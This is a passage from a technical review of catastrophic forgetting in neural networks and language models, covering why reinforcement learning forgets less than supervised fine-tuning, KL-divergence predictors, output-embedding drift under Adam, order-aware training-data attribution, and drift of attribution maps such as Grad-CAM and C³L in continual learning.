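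Those answers also have to be fairly recent. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned models on correct answers that the models had written before training began, and this still caused more forgetting than RL. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially, and it takes less compute than writing new answers at every step. Self-distillation, which Shenfeld later worked on, also trains a model on answers it has just written.

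The result was surprising because RL might seem more likely to displace old behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model to cover every answer in its target data, whereas RL lets it concentrate on a few good ones. Chen and colleagues examined this using bell curves to represent the old and new tasks. When the model was a single bell curve, it did forget slightly less with supervised fine-tuning. By the time each method had learned the new task equally well, the model's overlap with the old task had fallen by 0.64 with supervised fine-tuning and 0.70 with RL.

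When the model had two bell curves, one already covering the old task, the order reversed and RL forgot less. RL moved the second curve to the new task and left the first largely intact, while the supervised method shifted probability away from the first and lost 0.12 of the overlap. Chen and colleagues think a real language model is more like the second case because it already has many different behaviours. That is plausible, but the simulation only illustrates how the experimental result could arise.

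### A proposed predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues proposed that forgetting depends on how far a model's output probabilities move while it learns the new task. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, p and q, over the possible answers y:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) × log[p(y)/q(y)]

KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It isn't symmetrical, so KL(old‖new) and KL(new‖old) can differ. The predictor of forgetting is KL(old‖new), averaged over examples of the new task, so a developer can calculate it without any of the old data.

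Suppose a network has to tell even digits from odd ones, and any even digit counts as a correct answer to an even image. Shown a 4, the original network gives a probability of 0.4 to "4", 0.1 to "8" and 0.5 to "9". If an update removes the wrong answer and keeps the others in proportion, the new network gives 0.8 to "4" and 0.2 to "8", and its distance from the original, KL(new‖old), is 0.69. A network that always answers "8" is just as correct, but its distance is 2.30.

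Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the correct solution closest to the original model, among those the network can represent. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model toward whatever solution its labels specify, which may be much further away.

They tested the predictor on a small network that had learned both this digit task and how to recognise items of clothing. They trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothes. The table shows how well several measures of change predicted the forgetting. An R² of 1 would mean that a fitted curve predicted the forgetting perfectly.

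| What changed | R² |
|---|---|
| Output probabilities, KL(old‖new) | 0.96 |
| Output probabilities, KL(new‖old) | 0.93 |
| Weights, scaled by their importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Activity of hidden units (straight-line distance) | 0.55 |
| Weights, total change | 0.34 |

The third row is close to the quantity that elastic weight consolidation penalises, and it did much worse than either KL measure. The fourth row measures representational drift. Hidden activity drifted under both training methods, but the same amount of drift went with different amounts of forgetting.

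In another test, the researchers calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its original outputs. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than RL. This is good evidence that forgetting depends more on the answers a network ends up giving than on the algorithm that trains it.

The relationship is weaker in language models, where Shenfeld and colleagues obtained an R² of 0.71. They attributed the difference to measurement noise, but later results suggest that noise doesn't fully explain it. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested whether KL divergence predicts forgetting in Qwen and Llama models with seven and eight billion weights. On one dataset, a larger KL divergence went with more forgetting, but on a set of biomedical questions it often went with less. These results weaken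 the claim but don't refute it, because each correlation rested on only six results and would have to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also reports that output distance alone does not fully predict forgetting. In a three-billion-weight Qwen model, supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster than RL but disrupted more of the original circuits, the groups of components that work together on a task. The KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign, but Shenfeld and colleagues went too far in calling it an "empirical forgetting law". They themselves noted that nobody knew whether it held for the largest models, or why a shift on the new task should damage old knowledge.

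### Collision and erosion

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, offer a more detailed account of that damage. They calculate how one training step on a new token changes the probability of an old one. For the part of the effect that comes from changing the model's final layer, the formula is

change in log-probability of old token ≈ η × (g_old · g_new) × (h_old · h_new)

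η is the learning rate, and h is the final hidden activity used to predict each token. The vector g contains an error for every token in the vocabulary, equal to the target (1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest) minus the model's probability. The second dot product is the overlap between hidden patterns, as in the calculation for French's thesis. It is usually positive in language models, so whether a step helps or harms an old answer depends mainly on whether the two error vectors point in similar directions. A second, longer term covers the other layers.

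Further training can damage what a model has learned in two ways. In what Ren and colleagues call collision, a few training tokens conflict sharply with what the model already predicts, and its confidence in an old answer drops suddenly. In erosion, small conflicts accumulate over many training steps and gradually shift the model's behaviour in one direction.

To find likely collisions, they add up the squared errors in g for each token and call the total the token's energy. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.98 to one token and only 0.01 to the one in the training data. The energy is then about 1.94, close to the maximum of 2. If the model were unsure and spread its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the energy would be only 0.99. High energy occurs when the training data contradict a confident prediction. Such cases were common in supervised fine-tuning on other people's answers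 and rare when the model wrote its own, which would help explain why RL causes less forgetting.

Their main example of erosion involves two standard tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions that the model should answer with a letter from A to D, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems with worked solutions. Fine-tuning on these solutions trains the model to begin with phrases such as "To solve this", and each example slightly lowers the probability that it begins with an answer letter. Eventually the model may stop answering multiple-choice questions with a letter, even if it could still work out the right choice. This resembles spurious forgetting, in which the model keeps the knowledge but no longer applies it.

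The two processes responded to different remedies in these experiments, as expected if they are distinct. Ignoring training tokens with an energy above 1.5 or 1.8 better preserved general abilities at high learning rates and changed the GSM8K score by at most 2.6 percentage points, but it left the total probability of the letters A to D almost unchanged. Using a different answer format for the mathematics training protected the old multiple-choice behaviour, and the model still learned the mathematics. When the researchers swapped the two formats, the damage followed the format used in fine-tuning. This swap is the strongest evidence because the mathematical content stayed the same.

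*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a very simple classifier and supports the idea that format matters. Supervised examples caused forgetting even when every answer was correct, because the classifier also learned to prefer the correct answers used in the examples over other correct answers. Fitting that preference moved the boundary between right and wrong answers. RL avoided this problem by rewarding all correct answers equally, provided that the classifier started with no preference among them. The analysis covers only one-token answers, so it shows that style can cause forgetting but not how much forgetting it causes in real models.

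### Tokens missing from the new data

Han and colleagues found another source of forgetting in the final layer. A language model scores each token in its vocabulary using an output embedding, a list of weights applied to the final hidden activity. In the experiments on Korean text, much of the forgetting came from changes to the output embeddings of tokens that were rare or absent in the new text.

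They showed this by freezing one group of weights at a time during training. Freezing the output weights that received the smallest corrections, most of which belonged to such tokens, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five stable settings, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the corresponding input weights, or weights with similarly small corrections elsewhere in the network, made almost no difference.

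Each training step raises the score of the correct token and lowers the scores of all the others, so a token that never appears in the new text only has its score lowered. Each decrease is tiny, since the model already gives the token a very low probability, but the decreases add up and cause the damage.

The second feature is Adam, a widely used optimiser, which divides each correction by its recent typical size. Leaving out a minor term, the change in a weight is

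η × m / (s + ε)

where m is the recent average of the corrections, s is their typical size, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the corrections always point the same way, m and s are about equal, so the weight moves by nearly the full learning rate however small the corrections are. For example, with s at 0.00000005 and ε at its usual value of 0.00000001, the weight moves by 83% of the learning rate. Raising ε to 0.0001 cuts this to 0.05%.

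Han and colleagues made that change only for the output embeddings, leaving the optimiser unchanged for the rest of the network. It removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in seven stable settings, with models from four families and up to 12 billion weights, without impairing learning. In an eighth setting, training at the usual learning rate damaged the smallest model so badly that the change didn't help. Results also varied between repeated runs. With one model, two of six runs recovered little and learned less Korean.

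The method works best when the new text leaves out much of the old vocabulary, which a developer can check in advance by counting tokens. For the 410-million-weight Pythia model, 34% of the tokens in the old test material were rare in new mathematical text, compared with 56% for computer code and 63% for Korean. Forgetting also rose, from 0.04 nats for mathematics to 0.08 for code and 0.66 for Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned models on ordinary English instructions, most of the damage was elsewhere in the network, and the change to the optimiser removed only 6% to 15% of the damage. The finding explains forgetting after a switch to a new language or specialism better than forgetting after routine fine-tuning.

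It also shows a weakness in the KL predictor. On the new text, the missing tokens have probabilities close to zero both before and after training, so lowering them further hardly affects the KL divergence, but it can do serious harm on old text, where those tokens are often correct.

Repairing the output embeddings after training recovered less than 5% of the loss, because other changes in the same weights had compensated for the drift. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, removing one direction of change from each weight matrix restored most of the lost facts. The new data in that experiment were facts about people and products, so the missing knowledge was probably hidden in a simpler way.

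Changes to the final layer can also make later learning harder, which is the plasticity side of the stability–plasticity problem. Ren and colleagues trained a model on about 100 million tokens of medical text and periodically tested how quickly it could learn new material. It became slower at learning mathematics, programming and general question answering, but not at learning more medical text. Resetting the output embeddings to their original values restored part of the lost speed. They used the reset to find the cause but did not propose it as a remedy, because it might also discard some of what the model had learned from the medical text.

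## What does an explanation of a trained model take for granted?

Updating a language model can unintentionally change its old behaviour, either suddenly or gradually. It can also make explanations of that behaviour out of date. If a developer works out why a model gave a certain answer and then retrains the model, whether the explanation still applies depends partly on what kind it was, because different kinds of explanation hold different things fixed.

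### Three kinds of explanation

Researchers explain a model's output by crediting parts of the input, parts of the model, or examples in the training data. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that these approaches developed in separate fields but rely on the same techniques. Researchers can remove one of these parts or examples and see how the output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to a small change in it, or approximate the model with a simpler one.

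An attribution scores how much each part of an input contributed to the model's output. Occlusion, an early method for images, covers one patch at a time with a grey square and measures how much the prediction changes, while the weights stay fixed. Two methods can give different attributions for the same prediction, so comparing attributions before and after an update is informative only if both come from the same method.

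Some explanations score an internal part of the model (a unit, a layer or a circuit), often by disturbing its activity and measuring the effect on the output. These explanations also hold the weights fixed. Reusing one after an update means assuming that each part still has the same function and that later layers still use its output in the same way. Both assumptions can fail, for example when a feature changes direction and the old readout no longer detects it.

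Explanations by training history describe how the model would behave if it had been trained without a particular example. Leave-one-out retraining tests this directly by removing the example, training again and comparing the two models. The weights can change in this test, but the rest of the training has to stay fixed, including the other examples, the learning rule and, for an exact comparison, the starting weights and the order of the examples.

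### The argument from shared weights

For explanations by inputs or internal parts, the case for checking again after an update has three steps:

1. The explanation describes the computation that one set of weights performs.
2. An update aimed at one behaviour changes weights that many other behaviours share.
3. The update may therefore have changed the computation in question, so nobody can carry the explanation forward to the new version unchecked.

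French's 1999 review supports only the second step of this argument, and French did not make the argument itself. The review's closing list of open questions covers the brain, sleep and animal learning, but not how to explain what a trained network does.

The final-layer formula from Ren and colleagues is part of a more general one that covers every weight and expresses the second step. After one small training step on a new item, the log-probability of an old answer changes by approximately

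η × (gradient for the old answer · gradient for the new item)

Each gradient lists how much its log-probability would rise if each weight were increased slightly on its own. The two gradients are always orthogonal if the log-probabilities depend on separate weights, but not necessarily if they share weights.

As with the earlier cow classifier, the explanation can change even if the answer doesn't. Suppose a linear model multiplies two input numbers by the weights (1, 0) and adds the results, so it ignores the second number. For the input (0.8, −0.6), its answer is 0.8. A developer then trains the model on a new input, (0.6, 0.8), until it gives the target output of 0. The weights become (0.64, −0.48). The answer for (0.8, −0.6) is still 0.8, because that input is orthogonal to the new one, but the first number now contributes 0.512 and the second 0.288. The old explanation, that only the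 first number matters, is now false, and testing the model's answer to that input would not have revealed the change.

This argument gives a reason to check an old explanation, but not to think it is wrong. Some updates provably leave certain computations unchanged. For example, a sparse memory update does not affect the computation for inputs that use none of the changed slots. Other updates may change an explanation too little to matter. Only experiments can show how large the changes are in real networks.

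### Frozen models, version labels and coarser explanations

A frozen model doesn't forget, so an explanation that is right when a version comes out stays right for as long as that version runs. The argument therefore applies only to changes between versions, such as when a customer's model alias starts pointing to a new snapshot. Freezing the weights also doesn't settle where a behaviour came from. A frozen model usually went through several stages of training, and an explanation of its training history can be wrong on the day of release if it ignores their order.

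Another reply is that an explanation can name the version it describes. The statement "version 3 recognised cows mainly by their shape" remains true whatever happens later, because it makes no claim about version 4. Someone who uses version 4 still needs a reason to think that it works the same way. The label can't provide one, but readers can use it to see when an explanation is due for a check.

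The best-supported reply is that a coarse explanation may survive where a detailed one fails. For example, a model might still rely partly on a picture's background even though the exact scores for each pixel change. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, found a similar contrast in explanations based on training history. They trained small language models from scratch on a mixture of web text and artificial arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four formats: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, verbal instructions and computer code. They estimated how removing each 512-token block would affect the model's error on a type of problem absent from the training data.

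Changing the random seed, the batch size or the optimiser changed the ranking of individual blocks almost completely. The correlation between runs was never above 0.09. However, the model was sensitive to the same formats across runs. In the main model, worked examples and isolated facts were between 2.1 and 2.6 times as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data as a whole, and similarly common among the most harmful 5%.

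In a separate test, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues removed one format at a time from part of the training. When they removed the worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. The test problems used the same format as the worked examples, so some of this effect may come from the format rather than the arithmetic.

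This evidence is indirect, because the study compared separate training runs rather than successive versions of one model. A coarser explanation also has to be detailed enough for its purpose. Knowing that worked examples mattered might help a developer choose training data, but it wouldn't help someone trace a false statement to a particular document. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) coarsens the question differently. It treats a trained model as one of the many models that random choices in training could have produced, and estimates how changing the data would alter the whole range of possible models.

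### Learning one item at a time

The argument from shared weights would be much weaker if a network could learn one item without affecting anything else it had learned. In 2005 the philosophers Pierre Poirier, Robert Cummins and colleagues examined whether networks can do this. They called learning "atomistic" if it requires training only on the new item. People and most other animals seem to learn this way all the time, as when someone memorizes an aunt's new phone number.

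According to a research grant abstract listed on Grantome, accounts of learning usually assume that people acquire beliefs one at a time. To the extent that people do, fully distributed neural networks are a poor model of how they learn, even though such networks are good at perception and the control of movement.

One objection is that people don't learn beliefs in isolation either. Someone who learns the aunt's number may also come to believe that it starts with the same digits as the dentist's. Poirier and colleagues answered that people infer such extra beliefs from the new one, with some justification, so the new belief can still count as learned individually. Catastrophic forgetting lacks that justification. In McCloskey and Cohen's network, learning that 2 + 5 = 7 gave no reason to change the answer to 1 + 5.

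Poirier and colleagues were concerned with networks in which every weight can change whenever the network learns. They distinguished this from distributed coding, in which many units together represent each thing. A network can have a separate unit for each thing it represents and still leave all its weights open to change. This matters for explanations by internal parts because a unit that responds only to cats looks like a self-contained piece of knowledge, but later training on something else can still change the weights that make it respond to cats.

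They also doubted that dividing a network into modules would solve the problem. Modules reduce interference by limiting generalisation, which would be harmful in a domain that is mostly regular with some exceptions. The network would have to block generalisation only around the exceptions, whose locations aren't known in advance.

Poirier and colleagues thought the most promising remedy they reviewed was training on pseudopatterns along with the new item. This isn't strictly atomistic learning, but they noted that it looks very much like it from the outside. The difficulty for explanations is that an observer sees a network that has learned one new item, when the network has actually retrained on samples of everything it computes. Those samples include its responses to meaningless inputs, and Poirier and colleagues expected that preserving these responses would sometimes cause errors on similar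 inputs that do matter.

### How order changes an example's influence

In a network with shared weights, the contribution of a training item can depend on when the network was trained on it. The network's training history would be much easier to explain if each item added its own piece of knowledge independently, because a researcher could then list what each one contributed.

The two-weight model from earlier shows this. It starts with both weights at zero and fits item A exactly, then item B. Item A is the input (1, 0) with a target of 1, and item B is the input (0.6, 0.8) with a target of 0. Because both inputs have length 1, the model can fit an item exactly by adding the remaining error times the input to its weights.

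If A comes first, the weights become (1, 0). The output for B is then 0.6 when it should be 0, so learning B subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) from the weights and leaves (0.64, −0.48). This lowers the output for A from 1 to 0.64. If B comes first, the zero weights already give the right output, so B changes nothing. Learning A then changes the weights to (1, 0), and the output for A is 1.

| Training | Final weights | Answer for A (target 1) | Answer for B (target 0) |
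|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| A, then B | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| B, then A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| A and B alternately, many times | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

B's influence on the answer for A is the answer after training with B minus the answer after training without it. That is 0.64 − 1 = −0.36 if B comes second and 1 − 1 = 0 if B comes first. The items, targets and learning rule are the same in both cases, so a figure for B's influence means little without the order of training.

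The items do not conflict, since the weights (1, −0.75) fit both, and interleaved training reaches them quickly. After n rounds of training on A and then B, the answer for A is 1 − 0.36ⁿ, which is 0.994 after five rounds.

### Why influence functions miss the order

Retraining a large model once for every training example would cost far too much. Influence functions, a method from statistics, estimate the result of leave-one-out retraining from the finished model alone. The estimated change in an answer when an item is removed from the training data is

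(gradient of the answer) · H⁻¹ (gradient of the item's error)

The two gradients measure how the answer and the item's error change with each weight. The Hessian matrix, H, describes how the total error on the training data curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, accounts for how strongly the data constrain the weights. The formula uses gradients and curvature at the final weights only, so it doesn't include when the item appeared during training.

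In the example, with half the squared error as the error score, H has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). The gradient of B's error is a multiple of (0.6, 0.8), which H⁻¹ turns into (0, 1.25). The gradient of the answer for A is (1, 0), and its dot product with (0, 1.25) is zero. The influence function therefore gives B no influence on the answer for A, whichever came first. This is correct if B came first or the training was interleaved, but wrong if B came second and lowered the answer by 0.36.

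Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, connect this failure to catastrophic forgetting. When a model trains on one dataset and then another, influence functions assume that its final weights are optimal for both. Because of forgetting, the weights may no longer be optimal for the first. In the example, the weights (0.64, −0.48) fit B perfectly but leave an error of 0.36 on A.

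*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) adds that influence functions give identical training examples the same score even if one appeared at the start of training and the other at the end. Ignoring order is reasonable when a model's error has a single lowest point and training continues until the model reaches it. Large language models don't meet these conditions, and many see each piece of text only once.

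The scores can still be informative. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the data that taught a language model a particular grammatical pattern or fact. To confirm that the model had learned from the relevant sentences, they trained a second model without them. The examples that influence functions scored highest were relevant on average, but did not always contain the pattern or fact itself. A high score therefore makes an example worth investigating, but is weak evidence that the model learned something from it.

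### Methods that follow the training order

Wang and colleagues replaced the usual leave-one-out test with one that takes account of timing. It removes an example only from the training step where the model used it, keeps the rest of the run the same and compares the final models. To estimate the result without retraining, they start with the example's gradient at the weights the model had at that moment and carry it forward through every later step:

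change in final weights ≈ η × (I − ηH_last) … (I − ηH_next) × (gradient of the item's error at the time)

Each bracket represents one later training step. I is the identity matrix, which leaves the change as it is, and ηH subtracts the part of the change that the step corrects.

With η = 1, this estimate is exact for the two-weight model. If B comes last, no later step changes its contribution. B's gradient at the weights (1, 0) is 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8), so removing B would raise the answer for A by 0.36. If B comes first, its gradient is zero and so is its influence. The formula also shows how B changes A's contribution when B follows A. A originally added (1, 0) to the weights, and the step on B removes the part of this that lies in the direction of B's input, leaving (0.64, −0.48). French's overlap here measures how much of an earlier step's contribution a later step erases.

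Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small network that learned handwritten digits. Its estimates agreed closely with the results of retraining, while the influence function's estimates barely did. They then applied the method to a language model with 410 million weights. Training examples from a brief period at the start had a large influence on the final model, those from a long middle period had little, and influence rose again towards the end.

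Wang and colleagues explain why the low influence of the middle period is different from catastrophic forgetting. An example loses the most influence when later examples are similar to it, because the model would have learned the same thing from them. If the two-weight model trains on A twice in a row, it remembers A perfectly, but removing the first A doesn't change the result, so low influence doesn't show that a model has forgotten something.

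Following every step takes a great deal of memory. According to Bae and colleagues, the largest model to which anyone had applied the exact calculation had 300,000 weights. Their own method, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as roughly constant within each. It needs only a handful of saved copies of the model, six in most of their experiments. For a model that trained in two stages, SOURCE multiplies the effect of a first-stage example by

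exp(−ηKH)

where K is the number of steps in the second stage and H is that stage's average Hessian. In a direction where the second stage's error curves steeply, so that ηK times the curvature is 3, only 5% of the effect survives. Where the product is 0.1, about 90% survives.

Bae and colleagues tested this on image classifiers trained first on several kinds of image and then on another kind. They removed parts of the first dataset, retrained the classifiers, and compared the results with each method's predictions. SOURCE predicted the effects better than influence functions did. These tests covered fairly small networks and only two training stages, whereas a commercial language model may go through many more.

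Researchers can currently explain a short stretch of training much more reliably than a whole run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues used a method called MAGIC, which follows the exact sequence of training steps. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the numbers in the calculation grew by 0.4% to 0.5% per step. Even at 0.4%, that multiplies them by more than 10⁵⁰, and 44.7% of the blocks ended up with no finite score. Capping the numbers produced finite scores, but these hardly predicted what happened on retraining, with rank correlations of about 0.2. Over stretches of 100 steps in a larger model, the correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. The researchers also tried a shortcut, calculating the one-step product of gradients at a single point in training, but its predictions were close to chance.

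A single score for all of training can also hide opposite effects. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network on the properties of animals and plants. The network first learned to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds. At first, training on "dog" helped it learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, when it had to separate mammals from birds, the same example hindered its learning about sparrows. The researchers confirmed the reversal by retraining the network without the example.

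Order-aware methods also assume that the later training data is fixed. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that this assumption fails when the model's own behaviour affects what it trains on next. Removing one example would then change the later data as well as the weights. Reinforcement learning works this way, and with Cursor's Composer, users' reactions to the model also affect the later data. To explain how one early session influenced such a model, a researcher would have to estimate which later sessions would have gone differently without it.

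Researchers outside a company rarely have the training records or saved copies that these methods need, but they may be able to recover some information about the order of training from the model itself. *Fresh in memory* (2025) fine-tuned a language model in six stages, each on different data. When the model's internal activity was averaged over test examples from each stage, the six averages lay along a straight line in the order of training. A pattern like this could help show when a model learned something, but not how much that training contributed to a particular answer.

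## Can a model keep its answers but change its reasons?

In the two-weight example from the previous section, an update left the answer to one input unchanged but altered how much each part of the input contributed. The same could happen in a trained network, but it is hard to observe. Most researchers who have looked for such changes have studied image classifiers and displayed the attributions as maps of the image.

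### What an attribution map measures

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced one of the most widely used methods. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers apply small pattern detectors across the whole image. Each detector produces a grid of activities that shows how strongly its pattern is present at each position. Grad-CAM turns the grids in the last convolutional layer into a map:

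1. Choose a class, such as "cow", and calculate how much its score would rise if each activity in a grid rose slightly.
2. Average these values over the grid. The average is the grid's weight.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the results.
4. Set negative values to zero, which leaves only the regions that count in favour of the class.

Suppose the cow classifier from earlier has two 2 × 2 grids. In a picture of a cow on grass, the cow's shape produces an activity of 4 in the top-left cell of the first grid, and the grass produces an activity of 4 in the bottom-right cell of the second. All other cells are zero. To get the score for "cow", the network averages each grid, multiplies each average by its readout weight and adds the results. The table compares the original network with two possible updates.

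| Version | Readout weights | Score | Map, top left | Map, bottom right | Score without grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Update that switches to grass | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Update that moves the shape signal | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last version, the cow's shape activates the bottom-right cell of the grid instead of the top-left one. This can happen because a cell in the last layer usually receives input from a large part of the image, not just the part directly beneath it. Both updates change the map identically, but only one makes the classifier rely on grass. Removing the grass from the image shows which one.

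Selvaraju and colleagues checked Grad-CAM against occlusion, which covers patches of the image. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 would mean they ranked all regions in the same order. Three other methods did worse, at 0.17 to 0.22, but 0.254 is still low. A Grad-CAM map is therefore only a rough guide to how the model's output would change if part of the image were missing.

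### Saving the maps along with the images

Ebrahimi, Petryk and colleagues (2020), in *Remembering for the Right Reasons*, proposed that networks forget partly because they stop relying on the evidence they used before. They tested this by extending rehearsal. After each task, they stored some of its images as usual, along with the network's current map for each one. During later tasks, they added a penalty to the classification error:

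penalty = average over stored images of Σ |current map − saved map|

The sum runs over the cells of the map. A 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map takes 196 bytes, so the method needs almost no extra memory. In the cow example, the penalty would be 2 for either update, so it would also discourage the harmless one.

In one test, a network learned 100 bird species and then another 100 in ten groups, with only five training images for each new species. With rehearsal alone, its final accuracy on all 200 species was 19.8%. Adding the penalty raised this to 23.6%, while a network trained on all the species together reached 35.6%. The penalty also improved various other methods, typically by two to four percentage points on one set of everyday photographs and three to six on another.

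Preserving the maps therefore reduces forgetting modestly, but this doesn't show that models forget because their reasons change. The penalty also restricts how the last convolutional layer can change, and that restriction alone might reduce forgetting, much as elastic weight consolidation does by restricting the weights.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also checked whether the maps pointed to the birds. They counted a hit when the highest point of the map fell inside the bird's outline. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that came with a hit, averaged over the tasks. TOPIC is another method for learning new classes from a few examples.

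| Method | Just after learning each task | After all the tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | 80.0 | 68.9 | −11.1 |
| Rehearsal with map penalty | 82.1 | 70.3 | −11.8 |
| TOPIC | 91.0 | 88.4 | −2.6 |
| TOPIC with map penalty | 92.8 | 89.1 | −3.7 |

The fall from 80.0% to 68.9% is the paper's best evidence that a network can keep giving right answers while its maps shift. But the network got many fewer images right by the end, so the two percentages cover different sets of images, which may explain some of the fall. The paper's illustration of a drifting map isn't conclusive either, because the network's answer in that example also became wrong.

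The penalty raised the percentage of hits at both times but did not slow the decline. When Ebrahimi and colleagues counted hits for all answers, right or wrong, the penalty reduced the average decline from 17.4 to 15.6 points with rehearsal but increased it from 0.9 to 2.1 points with TOPIC.

### When the saved map is already wrong

In *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) object that a saved map may record a mistake. If a bird classifier already relies on foliage when it produces the map, the penalty will encourage it to keep doing so. They call this a "self-referential drift loop".

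Earlier experiments without maps make this objection plausible. Lee, Jung and Moon (2023), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on one task with a misleading cue and then on another without it. In general, methods that protected old learning more strongly carried more of the bias into the second task.

Elisha and colleagues' remedy, C³L, gets its targets from outside the classifier. A language model lists visible traits of each class, such as a curved beak, and the image-segmentation model SAM 3 marks where those traits appear in the stored images. During later training, one penalty pushes the attribution towards the marked regions. Another keeps the pattern of background attribution similar to a saved one but allows its total to shrink. Elisha and colleagues chose not to suppress the background completely because the list of traits may be incomplete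 and the background can provide useful context.

C³L calculates its maps by layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the class score among the pixels so that their shares add up to roughly the whole score. If the marked regions gain a larger share, the background must get a smaller one, which Elisha and colleagues call the crowding-out effect. The saved background pattern comes from the classifier, so the original objection still partly applies. Elisha and colleagues acknowledge that the method weakens existing misleading background cues but does not fully remove them.

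They tested C³L on the same 200 bird species, divided into ten tasks of 20. The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Accuracy was much higher than in the earlier test, where most tasks had only five training images per species.

| Method | Final accuracy (%) | Overlap of maps with birds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rehearsal | 64.34 | not reported |
| Saved-map penalty | 72.21 | 52.59 |
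| Saved-map penalty, using LRP | 73.25 | not reported |
| C³L | 79.73 | 58.77 |
| All species trained together | 83.04 | not reported |

The overlap was the area shared by the highlighted part of the map and the outline of the bird, divided by the total area that the two covered. Replacing Grad-CAM with LRP in the older method raised accuracy by only about one point, so the choice of attribution method explains little of C³L's advantage.

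C³L also uses information that the other methods lack about which parts of each image matter. In a separate test on photographs with labelled parts, Elisha and colleagues used those labels instead of the two AI models. Accuracy was 58.83%, compared with 51.34% for the saved-map penalty, so the advantage doesn't depend on those particular AI models. The advantage may still come from the extra information rather than from breaking a loop.

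A direct test of the loop would start with a classifier known to rely on the background and check whether the saved-map penalty makes that reliance last longer than rehearsal alone does. The bird results show no obvious sign of the problem. Maps from the saved-map method overlapped with the birds more than maps from two methods designed to remove bias, which scored 49.65% and 50.24%.

### Does a final score measure drift?

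The overlap scores describe finished networks, but explanation drift is a change between versions, so measuring it takes at least two scores. Two networks whose overlap stayed at 53% and 59% throughout would have different final scores, but neither would have drifted by this measure. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' results, the map penalty's lead over plain rehearsal shrank from 2.1 points just after each task to 1.4 points at the end, so the final gap is not evidence of less drift. An overlap score can also stay the same while the map moves from a bird's beak to its wing.

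In a separate analysis, Elisha and colleagues did track C³L over time, using a vision transformer and test images from the first task. The marked regions' share of the class score rose from 0.52 after the first task to 0.65 after the fifth and 0.72 after the tenth, while the background's share fell from 0.46 to 0.28. They did not track any other method this way, so the analysis can't show how much drift C³L prevents.

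It does show that C³L changes explanations considerably. Someone who examined the first version would have concluded that the background mattered almost as much as the bird's traits, which was no longer true by the tenth task. Elisha and colleagues describe the aim as "correct-not-preserve". That is reasonable for a classifier that relies on the wrong features, but it doesn't keep old explanations valid.

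Training on the maps also makes them weaker evidence of what the network relies on, because it might learn to produce better maps while still relying on the background almost as much. Elisha and colleagues accept that some of the improvement in overlap is expected from the design. But they trained ResNet-18 using LRP maps and evaluated it using Grad-CAM, so the improvement is not limited to the kind of map used in training.

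Elisha and colleagues' accuracy tests are more convincing because they don't involve maps. On photographs of skin conditions, where skin tone can mislead a classifier, C³L scored 60.47% and the saved-map method 38.69%. On images in which random noise served as a misleading cue, the scores were 64.19% and 31.49%. They also measured accuracy before and after a single round of fine-tuning on 2,500 images. On ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual positions and settings, ResNet-18 improved from 21.88% to 36.93% with C³L but fell to 21.56% with the saved-map method. This suggests that C³L changed what the network relied on, though it doesn't identify the cues.

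### How much depends on the attribution method

The way researchers calculate a map can also make it appear stable or unstable. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that nobody should call a model's explanations stable without naming the attribution method. They compare omitting the method to reporting statistical significance without naming the test.

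They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, such as pneumonia and tuberculosis. For the first ten passes through the data, they trained only the final classification layer, and for the next ten they fine-tuned the rest of the network as well. They compared maps from the eighth and nineteenth passes, using only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly both times. This avoids the problem in Ebrahimi and colleagues' figures, where the set of correct answers changed.

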